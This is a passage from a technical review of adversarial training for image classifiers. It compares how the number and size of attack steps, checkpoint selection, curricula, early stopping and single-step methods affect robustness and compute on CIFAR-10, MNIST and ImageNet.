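Zheng and colleagues keep each image's perturbation and continue from it in the next epoch. This makes sense only if a perturbation made for one epoch's weights still works on the next epoch's. They saved a network at three consecutive epochs, attacked each saved copy, and tested the resulting images on the network from the epoch after the third. Perturbations from all three copies scored above 0.93 on two measures of how well an attack carries over, one based on errors and one on loss. Perturbations from separately trained networks carried over less well.

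They then measured how strong an attack becomes this way. On CIFAR-10, taking one step per epoch for ten epochs reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step attack. On MNIST, doing this for 40 epochs matched a fresh 35-step attack. So a carried-over step was about as effective as a fresh one, even though the weights had changed in between.

Their training method, ATTA, works like this:

1. Load the image together with its perturbation from the previous epoch.
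2. Apply the usual random crop or flip to both, and record which one it was.
3. Run a small number of attack steps, often just one, from the stored perturbation. The budget still applies to the distance from the original image.
4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the crop or flip on the new perturbation, and store it.
6. Every few epochs, discard the stored perturbations and start again from small random ones.

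Steps 2 and 5 keep the perturbation aligned with the image. Otherwise, a perturbation made for one crop would land on the wrong pixels of the next. Step 6 is needed because the weights change drastically early in training, which makes the first perturbations useless later. The method must also store a perturbation for every training image. For CIFAR-10 that is about 150 million numbers, which are easy to store, but for ImageNet at the usual resolution it is about 190 billion.

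On MNIST, ATTA with one attack step reached 96.31% robust accuracy within five minutes, while conventional training took 65 minutes. On CIFAR-10, ATTA reached robustness comparable to that of conventional training in about two hours instead of 33, a speed-up of 14.1 times.

Using fewer attack steps accounts for only part of the training time saved on CIFAR-10. In Zheng and colleagues' own timings, going from ten steps to one makes training only 4.7 times faster. The remaining threefold speedup probably comes from training for fewer epochs.

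Both methods make "training attack steps" harder to count. ATTA may take one step per update, but the perturbation can contain ten epochs of steps. Free training also takes one step per update, but eight in a row on the same images. In both cases, the model trains on stronger examples than a fresh one-step attack would produce. (Researchers who study the inside of language models have a related technique, in which one perturbation persists across many updates.)

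### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Many researchers use a third attack, in addition to those in training and the final test, to choose which weights to keep. A network's robust accuracy on new images can peak and then fall as training continues, so they save the weights at intervals as checkpoints and keep the one with the highest accuracy under this attack. The robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' baseline peaked about an hour and a quarter into its hour and a half of training.

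They choose the checkpoint by running a 40-step attack on 1,024 images that they use for neither training nor testing. Doing this after every epoch would take about 8 million passes, or 7% of the number used in training. With 10,000 images, it would take 80 million. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, and a robust accuracy near 50% on 1,024 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat more precise because all checkpoints are tested on the same images.

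*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) both train with ten attack steps and keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy against ten steps. This takes little compute, but a weak attack may favour the wrong model. *Robust Alignment* compares two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES, on a small CIFAR-10 network. MART was ahead by 1.5 points against ten attack steps, but TRADES was ahead by 0.9 under AutoAttack. MART was still ahead at 100 steps of the same attack, so adding steps would not have revealed the problem. This comparison was between training methods, not checkpoints from one run, but choosing checkpoints by ten-step accuracy could go wrong in the same way.

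Durgule chose checkpoints by their accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. This is risky because adversarial training tends to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

### Step counts in published work

The table below lists the steps per run of the attack. A dash means that the table gives no selection count.

| Year | Work | Training | Choosing a checkpoint | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Wang, Ye and colleagues, three image datasets | 10 | 10 | 10 and 100, plus AutoAttack |
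| 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | – | 20 |
| 2026 | Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 0 | 20, three runs |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 100 and 200, with restarts |
| 2020 | Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 10 with five restarts, plus AutoAttack; 1,000 in some comparisons |
| 2019 | Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, free | 1 per update, 8 per batch | none | 20 and 100 |
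| 2019 | Shafahi and colleagues, ImageNet | 2 | – | 10, 50 and 100 |
| 2019 | Zheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10, conventional | 1 to 10 | – | 20 |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | none | 1, 7 and 20 |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 40 | – | 1, 40 and 100, up to 20 restarts |

Most of these works use more steps in their longest test than in training. The exceptions are Durgule's test and Pang and colleagues' standard PGD test, which uses ten steps, like their training. Both tests still take more steps per image than a single training attack because they repeat the attack from several starting points. Durgule's three runs total 60 steps, and Pang and colleagues' restarts total at least 50.

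Some papers also report tests with fewer steps than they used in training, alongside longer tests for comparison. Mądry and colleagues include one-step tests of their 7-step and 40-step models, and Fiez and colleagues used a five-step attack on a model trained against ten steps. So the usual pattern of testing with more steps than training holds for a paper's strongest test, but not for every robust accuracy it reports.

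Training does not always use one to ten steps either. Training on MNIST, for example, has used 40. Each step there takes little compute because the images are small and greyscale and the network is simple.

Doldo and colleagues repeat a long-standing recommendation to test with at least 1,000 attack steps. Among the works in the table, only Pang and colleagues report a plain PGD test with that many. The number is sometimes hard to find. For example, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) labels a column of its main results "PGD" and leaves the details to an appendix.

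The table lists examples, not a representative sample, so it can't show what share of researchers follow each practice. It also can't show which number of steps works best, because the papers differ in too many other ways. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of about twenty adversarial training methods and found that weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and training length differed between them. In their own experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which could easily hide the effect of a few extra attack steps.

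The rows are also not independent. Pang and colleagues took their default settings from an earlier paper by Rice and colleagues, and Wang, Ye and colleagues took theirs from Pang and colleagues, including the 110 epochs. Shafahi and colleagues used a 20-step test because Mądry and colleagues had. Ten training steps and 20 test steps may be common partly because people copy settings that worked before, which also makes new results easier to compare with old ones. Gowal and colleagues tried more than ten training steps and reported no significant improvement.

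## Experiments that vary the number of training attack steps

Using ten attack steps in training may be common out of habit, but several groups have checked the number by training models that differ only in the training attack and testing them all in the same way.

### From one to sixteen steps on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with between 1 and 16 attack steps, at a budget of 8/255. They evaluated every model with their usual final test, which used up to 3,000 attack steps per image. They ran the comparison once with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and once with 500,000 extra images that another classifier had labelled.

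The step size α changed with the number of steps K:

$$\alpha = \max(1.25\,\epsilon/K,\; 0.007)$$

The minimum step size of 0.007, about 1.8/255, applies to attacks with six or more steps. The last column of the table shows the step size times the number of steps, which is the farthest a pixel value can move.

| Training steps | Step size | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images | Farthest move |
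|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% | 76.64% | 41.79% | 10/255 |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% | 92.34% | 53.93% | 10/255 |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 91.80% | 55.49% | 10/255 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 90.99% | 57.93% | 14/255 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% | 18/255 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 90.73% | 58.87% | 29/255 |

Without extra images, going from eight steps to ten added 0.75 points of robust accuracy, and going from ten to 16 added 0.51. For the increase from four steps to eight, the paper's text gives a gain of 2.59 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by 2.14.

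The gain beyond ten steps is hardly larger than the noise. The ten-step accuracy is a mean over ten training runs, with a spread of 0.23 points. Each of the other rows reports only the better of two models, chosen on validation images, which tends to raise the result slightly. However, the runs with extra images show almost the same gain, 0.46 points. This mixed evidence may be why the paper concludes in an appendix that stronger training attacks improve robustness, but says elsewhere that more than ten steps brought no significant improvement.

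Part of the gain between four and ten steps may come from the attack moving farther rather than searching more carefully. Four steps can move a pixel value at most 10/255 in a box 16/255 wide, which leaves three-eighths of pixel values short of the edge they are moving toward. That share falls to about one-ninth at eight steps and zero at ten. Two and four steps cover the same distance, so comparing them isolates the effect of dividing the path more finely. Going from two steps to four gained only 0.16 points with CIFAR-10 alone, but 1.56 with the extra images.

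The one-step model did far worse than the others, even on clean images. Some failures are specific to one-step training, but Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps also often produces gradient masking, where the model's gradients are misleading and the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

The computation used for extra attack steps could instead be used for more training epochs. Gowal and colleagues separately varied the number of epochs while keeping ten attack steps. Training for 100 epochs with ten steps takes 1,100 passes per image and gave 49.89% robust accuracy. Training for 200 epochs with four steps takes 1,000 passes and gave 47.91%, so here it was better to cut epochs than steps. With about half that computation, 200 epochs with two steps gave 47.75%, slightly more than the 47.25% from 50 epochs with ten steps. The two-step model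 was also nine percentage points more accurate on clean images.

Some changes that need no extra attack steps raised measured robustness more than going from 10 steps to 16. For example, keeping a running average of the network's weights and testing the network with those averaged weights added 1.41 points.

### Fewer, larger steps

Wang, Ma and colleagues varied the number of training attack steps and the step size separately on CIFAR-10. With the step size fixed at ε/6, training with 10 to 40 steps gave very similar robustness. With the number of steps fixed at 20, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best results and ε/8 gave the worst. Twenty steps of ε/8 can cover 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε-wide box of allowed perturbations, so a lack of distance does not explain the worse result.

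Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, compared training with ten attack steps and with five, using two kinds of attack. One was ordinary PGD with steps of 2/255. The other left out the sign function, so each pixel value changed in proportion to its gradient entry, and used a very large step size and some momentum (part of each step's direction carried over to the next). They tested the trained models with 20 steps of ordinary PGD. Halving the number of training steps lowered accuracy under this test by 2.31 points for training with ordinary PGD, from 47.26% to 44.95%, but by only 0.69 points for training with the variant, from 49.54% to 48.85%.

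Their measurements of the attacks suggest why. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, five steps of 2/255 left accuracy at 55.53%, and 20 steps brought it down to 45.88%. Five steps of 8/255 came within a point of that, at 46.63%, and five steps of the variant reached 46.49%. In the training comparison, ordinary PGD used only the small steps, and larger ones might have closed much of the gap without the new attack. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) cites a paper by Wang and Zhang for a similar finding, that some CIFAR models are about as robust after training with fewer, larger steps.

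Step size can matter even with only one step. In *SORA* (2026), removing an adaptive step size from one-step training on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, lowered accuracy against a ten-step attack from 45.56% to 17.23%.

### Thirty or forty steps on unbalanced data

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has ten times as many training images as the smallest. Their method trains on clean images for 40 epochs and then on adversarial images for 60. They varied the number of attack steps:

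| Training steps | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% | 54 |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% | 85 |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% | – |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% | 208 |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% | 270 |

The jump of more than 11 points between five and ten steps is probably weak evidence against short training attacks, because the five-step model seems to have trained on smaller perturbations than the others. The ten-step results are identical to those for a step size of 1/255 in the paper's separate comparison of step sizes, so all these runs seem to have used 1/255. The attack starts almost exactly at the original image, so five steps of that size can reach little more than 5/255 from it, short of the 8/255 budget. The five-step model's higher clean accuracy fits this explanation.

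With ten or more steps, every attack could reach the edge of the box. Training with thirty steps instead of ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack by two points but took 2.4 times as long. Forty steps took even longer and scored a point lower than thirty, so differences of that size may be noise. Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend ten steps as a practical compromise.

The step-size comparison is hard to interpret because one AutoAttack figure may be a misprint. At ten steps, raising the step size from 2/255 to 3/255 increases the reported AutoAttack accuracy from 31.05% to 37.74%. The model trained with the 3/255 step size has a lower accuracy, 36.20%, under PGD, which is normally the weaker attack and should leave accuracy higher.

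For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, these experiments support training with an attack of about ten steps, each of size 2/255, which Wang, Ye and colleagues still used in 2026. Longer attacks may add 0.5 to 2 percentage points of robust accuracy, and shorter ones can come close if their steps are large enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations.

### Clean images and batch normalisation on ImageNet

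Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that the same cut in training steps can reduce robustness slightly or severely, depending on the rest of the training setup. They trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and tested every model with 2,000 attack steps. Their targeted attack tries to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000. This is harder than causing any error, so their robust accuracies aren't comparable with those of Shafahi and colleagues.

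The experiments compared training on adversarial images alone with training on clean and adversarial images together. They also tested logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the network's raw class scores for a clean image and its adversarial copy. The table gives accuracy under the 2,000-step test attack.

| Training steps | Adversarial only | Clean and adversarial | Clean and adversarial, logit pairing | Clean and adversarial, separate normalisation | Separate normalisation, logit pairing |
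|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.2% | 32.9% |

When training used only adversarial images, reducing the attack from 30 steps to five lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points, raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 67.0%, and cut the computation to about a fifth. The same reduction removed all robustness when training also included clean images.

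The step size was 1/255 for 30 and 20 steps, 2/255 for ten and 4/255 for five. The three shorter attacks could therefore all move a pixel value by a total of 20/255, and differed only in the number and size of the steps. This makes the comparison between them cleaner than the one on CIFAR-10.

Xie and Yuille attribute the drop in robustness from adding clean images to adversarial training to batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and stored averages of these at test time. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so in a mixed batch the layer rescales both with statistics that suit neither.

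To check this, they gave the network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other weights. At test time, they used the adversarial set for every image, since a real system wouldn't know which images had been altered. With 30 training steps, robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.3%. They also tried group normalisation, which rescales each image separately, and mixed training reached 39.0%.

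These results strongly implicate batch normalisation, but they leave two findings unexplained. With separate normalisation, robust accuracy still fell by 7.1 points when training used five steps instead of 30, twice the drop without clean images. Robust accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the share of clean images grew. It was 15.3% with 60% of the clean images and 20.9% with all of them.

Different statistics for clean and adversarial images don't by themselves explain why mixing the two in training does so much more harm when the training attack is short. Gradient masking may contribute, since the mixed model trained with five attack steps scored 41.5% against a ten-step test attack and 0% against a 2,000-step one. Xie and Yuille report that mixing is safe on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and they cite other work that found it safe on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that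 clean and adversarial images differ less in those cases.

They studied the effect of training steps in logit pairing in more detail because their own model was much more robust than earlier ones. Starting from the original settings, they changed the optimiser, learning rate, starting points, number of GPUs and network one at a time. All seven versions trained with ten steps had between 0.7% and 3.3% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack. Training with 30 steps instead of ten then raised accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%. Against a ten-step attack, the same two models scored 47.3% and 48.8%, so the shorter test showed little of the difference between them.

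Xie and Yuille made a small change to batch normalisation in the model trained only on adversarial images, by using the stored averages during the last ten training epochs as well as in testing. This brought the five-step model to 37.8%, close to the 38.2% of the unmodified 20-step model.

### Starting with weak attacks

These experiments all kept the number of attack steps fixed throughout adversarial training. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) instead increases it along the way. Training starts on clean images, with zero attack steps, and the number rises once the model has high accuracy against the current attack. The stated reason is that a model trained against a strong attack from the beginning seems to overfit to that attack, and so does less well on test data.

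Wang, Ma and colleagues found some evidence that weak attacks are enough early in training. When they trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 made the final model more robust. They also measured FOSC, which is zero when an attack has fully converged. It was lower at epoch 10 than later, so the attack came closest to converging during the period when a weak attack was enough. Deng's analysis of two-layer networks fits this pattern. Deng found that projected gradient attacks are reliable early in training and expects them to converge more slowly later, as the loss and its gradients shrink.

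The same number of steps can nearly finish the attack on some images but not on others, so Wang, Ma and colleagues based their schedule on a limit on FOSC instead of the number of steps. The limit starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero by epoch 100, and the attack on each image stops once its FOSC is below the limit or it has taken ten steps. They compared this schedule with standard training and with the step-count curriculum. The last column of the table uses a 30-step attack with a loss based on the work of Carlini and Wagner.

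| Network and training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Small, step-count curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Small, FOSC schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Large, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Large, step-count curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Large, FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

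The step-count curriculum hardly changed accuracy against PGD, and on the large network it lost 4.5 points against an attack using the Carlini–Wagner loss. The FOSC schedule did better, but on the large network its lead over standard training shrank from 2.9 points to 0.5 when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner loss. Much of its advantage may therefore be specific to attacks like the one used in training. The gain also shrank when Wang, Ma and colleagues lowered the perturbation budget to 2/255, which makes the search easier even for a short attack.

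More recent methods use no attack in the early epochs. TAET starts with 40 epochs on clean images, which raised clean accuracy by 7.19 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.04 points compared with skipping that stage. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses ordinary training for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs, then adversarial training with 20 attack steps. An ordinary epoch took 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124, so this saved 8% to 25% of the training time.

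### Stopping once the model is fooled

A schedule by epoch treats all images alike, although some need far fewer steps than others. Pang and colleagues therefore list gradually strengthening the attack and stopping it early as separate techniques. The best-known version of early stopping is friendly adversarial training, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. It has a maximum number of steps K and a number of extra steps τ:

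1. Before each attack step, check whether the model misclassifies the current image.
2. If it doesn't, take another step, up to K in total.
3. Once it does, take τ more steps, if the maximum allows, and stop.

The attack takes at most K steps, and τ is the number of extra steps allowed once an image fools the model. With K = 10 and τ = 1, an image that fools the model after three steps gets a fourth, while one that never fools it gets all ten. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD.

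Stopping an attack at the model's first error departs from the min-max objective, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the highest loss within the allowed perturbation is sometimes the wrong aim. After an attack has crossed the model's decision boundary, further steps can push the altered image deep into another class's region. The model must then fit nearby images with conflicting labels. The researchers plotted the internal outputs of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Full 20-step attacks mixed the two classes heavily, while attacks that stopped at the first error did not.

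They then varied τ, the number of extra attack steps, and repeated each training run five times. Clean accuracy fell as τ rose. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off after about two extra steps, even when tested with a 100-step attack. The average number of steps per image grew during training without any schedule, because the model became harder to fool. Friendly training also starts with short attacks and ends with longer ones, but the number of steps depends on the image.

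On a large CIFAR-10 network with a training budget of 8/255, friendly training had higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training (89.34% vs. 87.30%) and about the same accuracy against 20 steps of PGD (46.13% vs. 45.80%). Compared with the FOSC schedule of Wang, Ma and colleagues, friendly training was four points better on clean images but 2.6 points worse under attack. With the TRADES variant, stopping early raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and left accuracy against 100 steps almost unchanged, at 55.34% compared with 55.47%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers instead of retraining the models, so small differences mean little.

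These results agree with a 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, which reports that curricula and early stopping improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness. They are also consistent with the gains that Gowal and colleagues found from longer attacks, because friendly training still runs up to K steps on every image that the model classifies correctly and stops early only on images where the attack has already succeeded.

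Friendly training became more robust when Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubled the training budget to 16/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255. Accuracy against a 20-step attack rose to 49.86%, with clean accuracy at 87.00%. In their experiments with a smaller network, standard adversarial training failed once the training budget exceeded about 15/255, but friendly training with small τ still worked. A larger budget can also help standard training. Gowal and colleagues raised it from 8/255 to 9.6/255 with ten full attack steps, and robust accuracy rose by one percentage point, about twice the gain from using 16 steps instead of ten.

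## Training with a single attack step

Cutting the training attack from ten steps to four or five usually lowers robust accuracy by a few points, but cutting it to one can leave a model with no robustness. One-step training still works well under some conditions and takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers have put a lot of effort into learning when it fails and how to prevent that.

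### How one-step training came to work

Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM-trained networks had almost no accuracy against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the gradient step, but their models were still vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the method because free adversarial training also takes one attack step per weight update, yet produces robust models. Free training starts attacks from perturbations left over from other images. These are poor starting points, so Wong and colleagues guessed that any start away from the original image would work. Their method picks a random point in the box, takes one step and clips the result. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, tested against an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

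| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the failure | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
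| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training is as effective as PGD training. This holds when their results are compared with the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues published for a different network under a weaker test. However, their own seven-step model, trained on the same fast schedule, was 4.6 percentage points more robust than their best one-step model and took 5.7 times as long to train. The time advantage of one-step training is smaller when both methods train to the same robust accuracy, because seven-step training needed fewer epochs to reach it. One-step training reached 45% in about six minutes and seven-step training in about 17.

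The robustness from single-step training is real, at least on a small scale. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with a single attack step and one with 40, and calculated their true robust accuracy with an exact solver. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it was 96.8% for the one-step network and 96.7% for the 40-step network. Testing with a 50-step attack had given 97.53% and 97.66%, less than a percentage point too high in both cases.

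### What the collapse looks like

A network trained with a single attack step can gain robustness for some time and then lose all of it within one or a few epochs. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in an 18-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. In the same epoch, accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

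Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, saw the same thing with a random start when they trained for 200 epochs instead of a few dozen. Their network first collapsed around epoch 22, recovered around epoch 45, and collapsed for good soon after epoch 70. Accuracy against FGSM on the training images rose to 100%. On test images, the finished models averaged 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.1% against a 50-step attack.

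These models were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, where they averaged 84.5%. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and the network may have learned to use it. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the model already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%.

The random start seems to be close to its limit at a budget of 8/255. It worked for Wong and colleagues over short training runs but failed for Kim and colleagues over a long one. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that it worked on an 18-layer network and failed on a wider one. Results on ImageNet at 6/255 conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 20.6% robust accuracy without the random start and 0.1% with it. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*,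 got 0.08% without it and 16.49% with it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs, so the difference may be partly luck.

### Why one step stops working

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear inside the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

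Here η is a random perturbation inside the box. The value is 1 if the gradient has the same direction at both points and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. In the collapse at epoch 23, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Their measurements and those of Kim and colleagues suggest the following sequence:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear inside the box, so one step gets close to the worst point. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss.
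2. Every FGSM example lies at the full distance ε along the attack direction. Training lowers the loss there, without checking the points in between.
3. The loss starts to rise and then fall along that direction. Kim and colleagues found images that the model classified correctly at the full distance but wrongly part of the way there.
4. The gradient at the original image still points up the near side of this bump, and the full step lands beyond it. The loss there is low, so the weight update does nothing about the bump.
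5. The bump grows. The gradients become much larger, by a factor of about 35 at the highest point, and change direction over short distances. The single step then fails in its direction as well as its length.

For example, let t be the distance along the attack direction, from 0 to 8, and let the loss be c·t·(8 − t), where c is positive and depends on the weights. The slope at t = 0 is 8c, which is positive, so one full step goes to t = 8, where the loss is zero for any c. The highest loss is 16c, at t = 4. One-step training minimizes only the loss at t = 8, so it does not push c down.

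Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the failure even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find such a filter in deep networks. Huang and colleagues found that the loss became distorted first around training images with large gradients. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with increasingly large steps, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients.

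Newer explanations of the collapse describe changes inside the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model almost completely forgets features that several classes share. The measurements come from before and after the collapse, so this forgetting may as easily be a consequence as a cause.

### What the remedies change

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples need to cover the whole box, while plain FGSM produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every ten-step PGD example to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so using only corners did not reduce robustness.

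They argue that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. After clipping, Wong and colleagues' perturbations are on average about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, FGSM with that step size and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. A shorter step makes the straight-line estimate of the loss more accurate but leaves the outer part of the box unsearched, so it is a poor solution for large budgets.

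Their own remedy, GradAlign, keeps the full step and changes the loss surface by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. The bump in the example above would incur this penalty, since the slope is positive on one side of t = 4 and negative on the other. Computing the penalty's effect on the weights requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM. The penalty's strength also needs tuning for each budget.

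De Jorge and colleagues instead use more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, shifts each pixel value by a random amount of up to 2ε, takes one step of size ε from there, and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation budget, so a pixel value can end up as far as 3ε from the original. These perturbations are considerably longer than FGSM's, yet the collapse doesn't happen, so length can't be the whole explanation. The amount of noise matters more than length. At a budget of 8/255, a step of 10/255 led to 0% robust accuracy with noise of up to 4/255, but 49.68% with noise of up to 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss stays nearly linear after N-FGSM training, much as with GradAlign, and suggest that the noise smooths it.

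Kim and colleagues keep the direction of the single step and vary its length. Their method tests the model at two to four evenly spaced points along the step and trains on the nearest one that the model gets wrong, or on the far end if it gets none wrong. The checks need only forward passes, which take less compute than full attack steps. In the example above, a single check halfway would land on the peak. However, choosing the nearest error gives the model easier examples, which may be why this method tends to produce high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues got better robustness by multiplying the perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1 instead.

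ATAS, a method by Huang and colleagues, gives every image its own step size. It keeps a running average of each image's squared gradient norm and takes smaller steps for images with large gradients. This can prevent the collapse without weakening the attack overall. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, training stayed stable with adaptive steps averaging 10.8/255 but collapsed with fixed steps of 8/255. Like ATTA, ATAS also starts from the perturbation of the previous epoch.

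### Robustness and cost at several budgets

De Jorge and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 18-layer network, and tested them using an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Each column uses the same budget for training and testing. Compute is relative to FGSM training, which takes two passes per image. I calculated the compute for the multi-step attacks the same way.

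| Training | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 67.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 66.12% | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.09% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 | 60.51% | 33.01% | 13.11% | 1.88% |
| Free training | 1.6 | 62.47% | 46.03% | 22.99% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 67.13% | 48.14% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
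| Two steps | 1.5 | 67.62% | 49.58% | 38.13% | 9.60% |
| Ten steps | 5.5 | 68.29% | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

At 4/255, plain FGSM comes within 1.2 points of ten-step training with less than a fifth of the computation. At larger budgets it needs a modification to stay stable, and the gap between N-FGSM and ten-step training grows from 3.2 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 16/255. Two steps don't guarantee stability either. The two-step result of 9.60% at 16/255 is an average over three runs that differed widely, which suggests that only some of them collapsed.

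Huang and colleagues tested ATAS separately, under AutoAttack. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, it reached 45.38% robust accuracy in 0.30 hours of training, compared with 45.97% in 1.23 hours for ten-step training. On a wider network, it reached 48.72% in 1.63 hours, compared with 51.27% in 8.49 hours for ten-step training. With the help of its stored perturbations, ATAS almost matches ten-step training on the smaller network at 8/255.

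Kim and colleagues report lower robustness for most methods at 8/255 under a 50-step attack, including 31.7% for GradAlign and 40.5% for seven-step training. They trained for 200 epochs and used the final weights. In a similar long run, de Jorge and colleagues found that the robustness of N-FGSM peaked at 48.48% and ended at 36.56%, with no sudden collapse. Researchers call this slower decline robust overfitting, and it also affects PGD training.

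### Results from 2025 and 2026

One-step training has improved since then, but the collapse remains a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) prevents it at 8/255 by adapting the norm used to compute the single step, which requires only 2% more computation than FGSM training. Combined with a noisy start and a term that encourages consistent outputs, the method reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, within half a percentage point of the best one-step methods in the same comparison.

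That is higher than the 45.97% that Huang and colleagues got from ten-step training. But the newer recipe includes other improvements that might also help ten-step training, so one step isn't necessarily better than ten.

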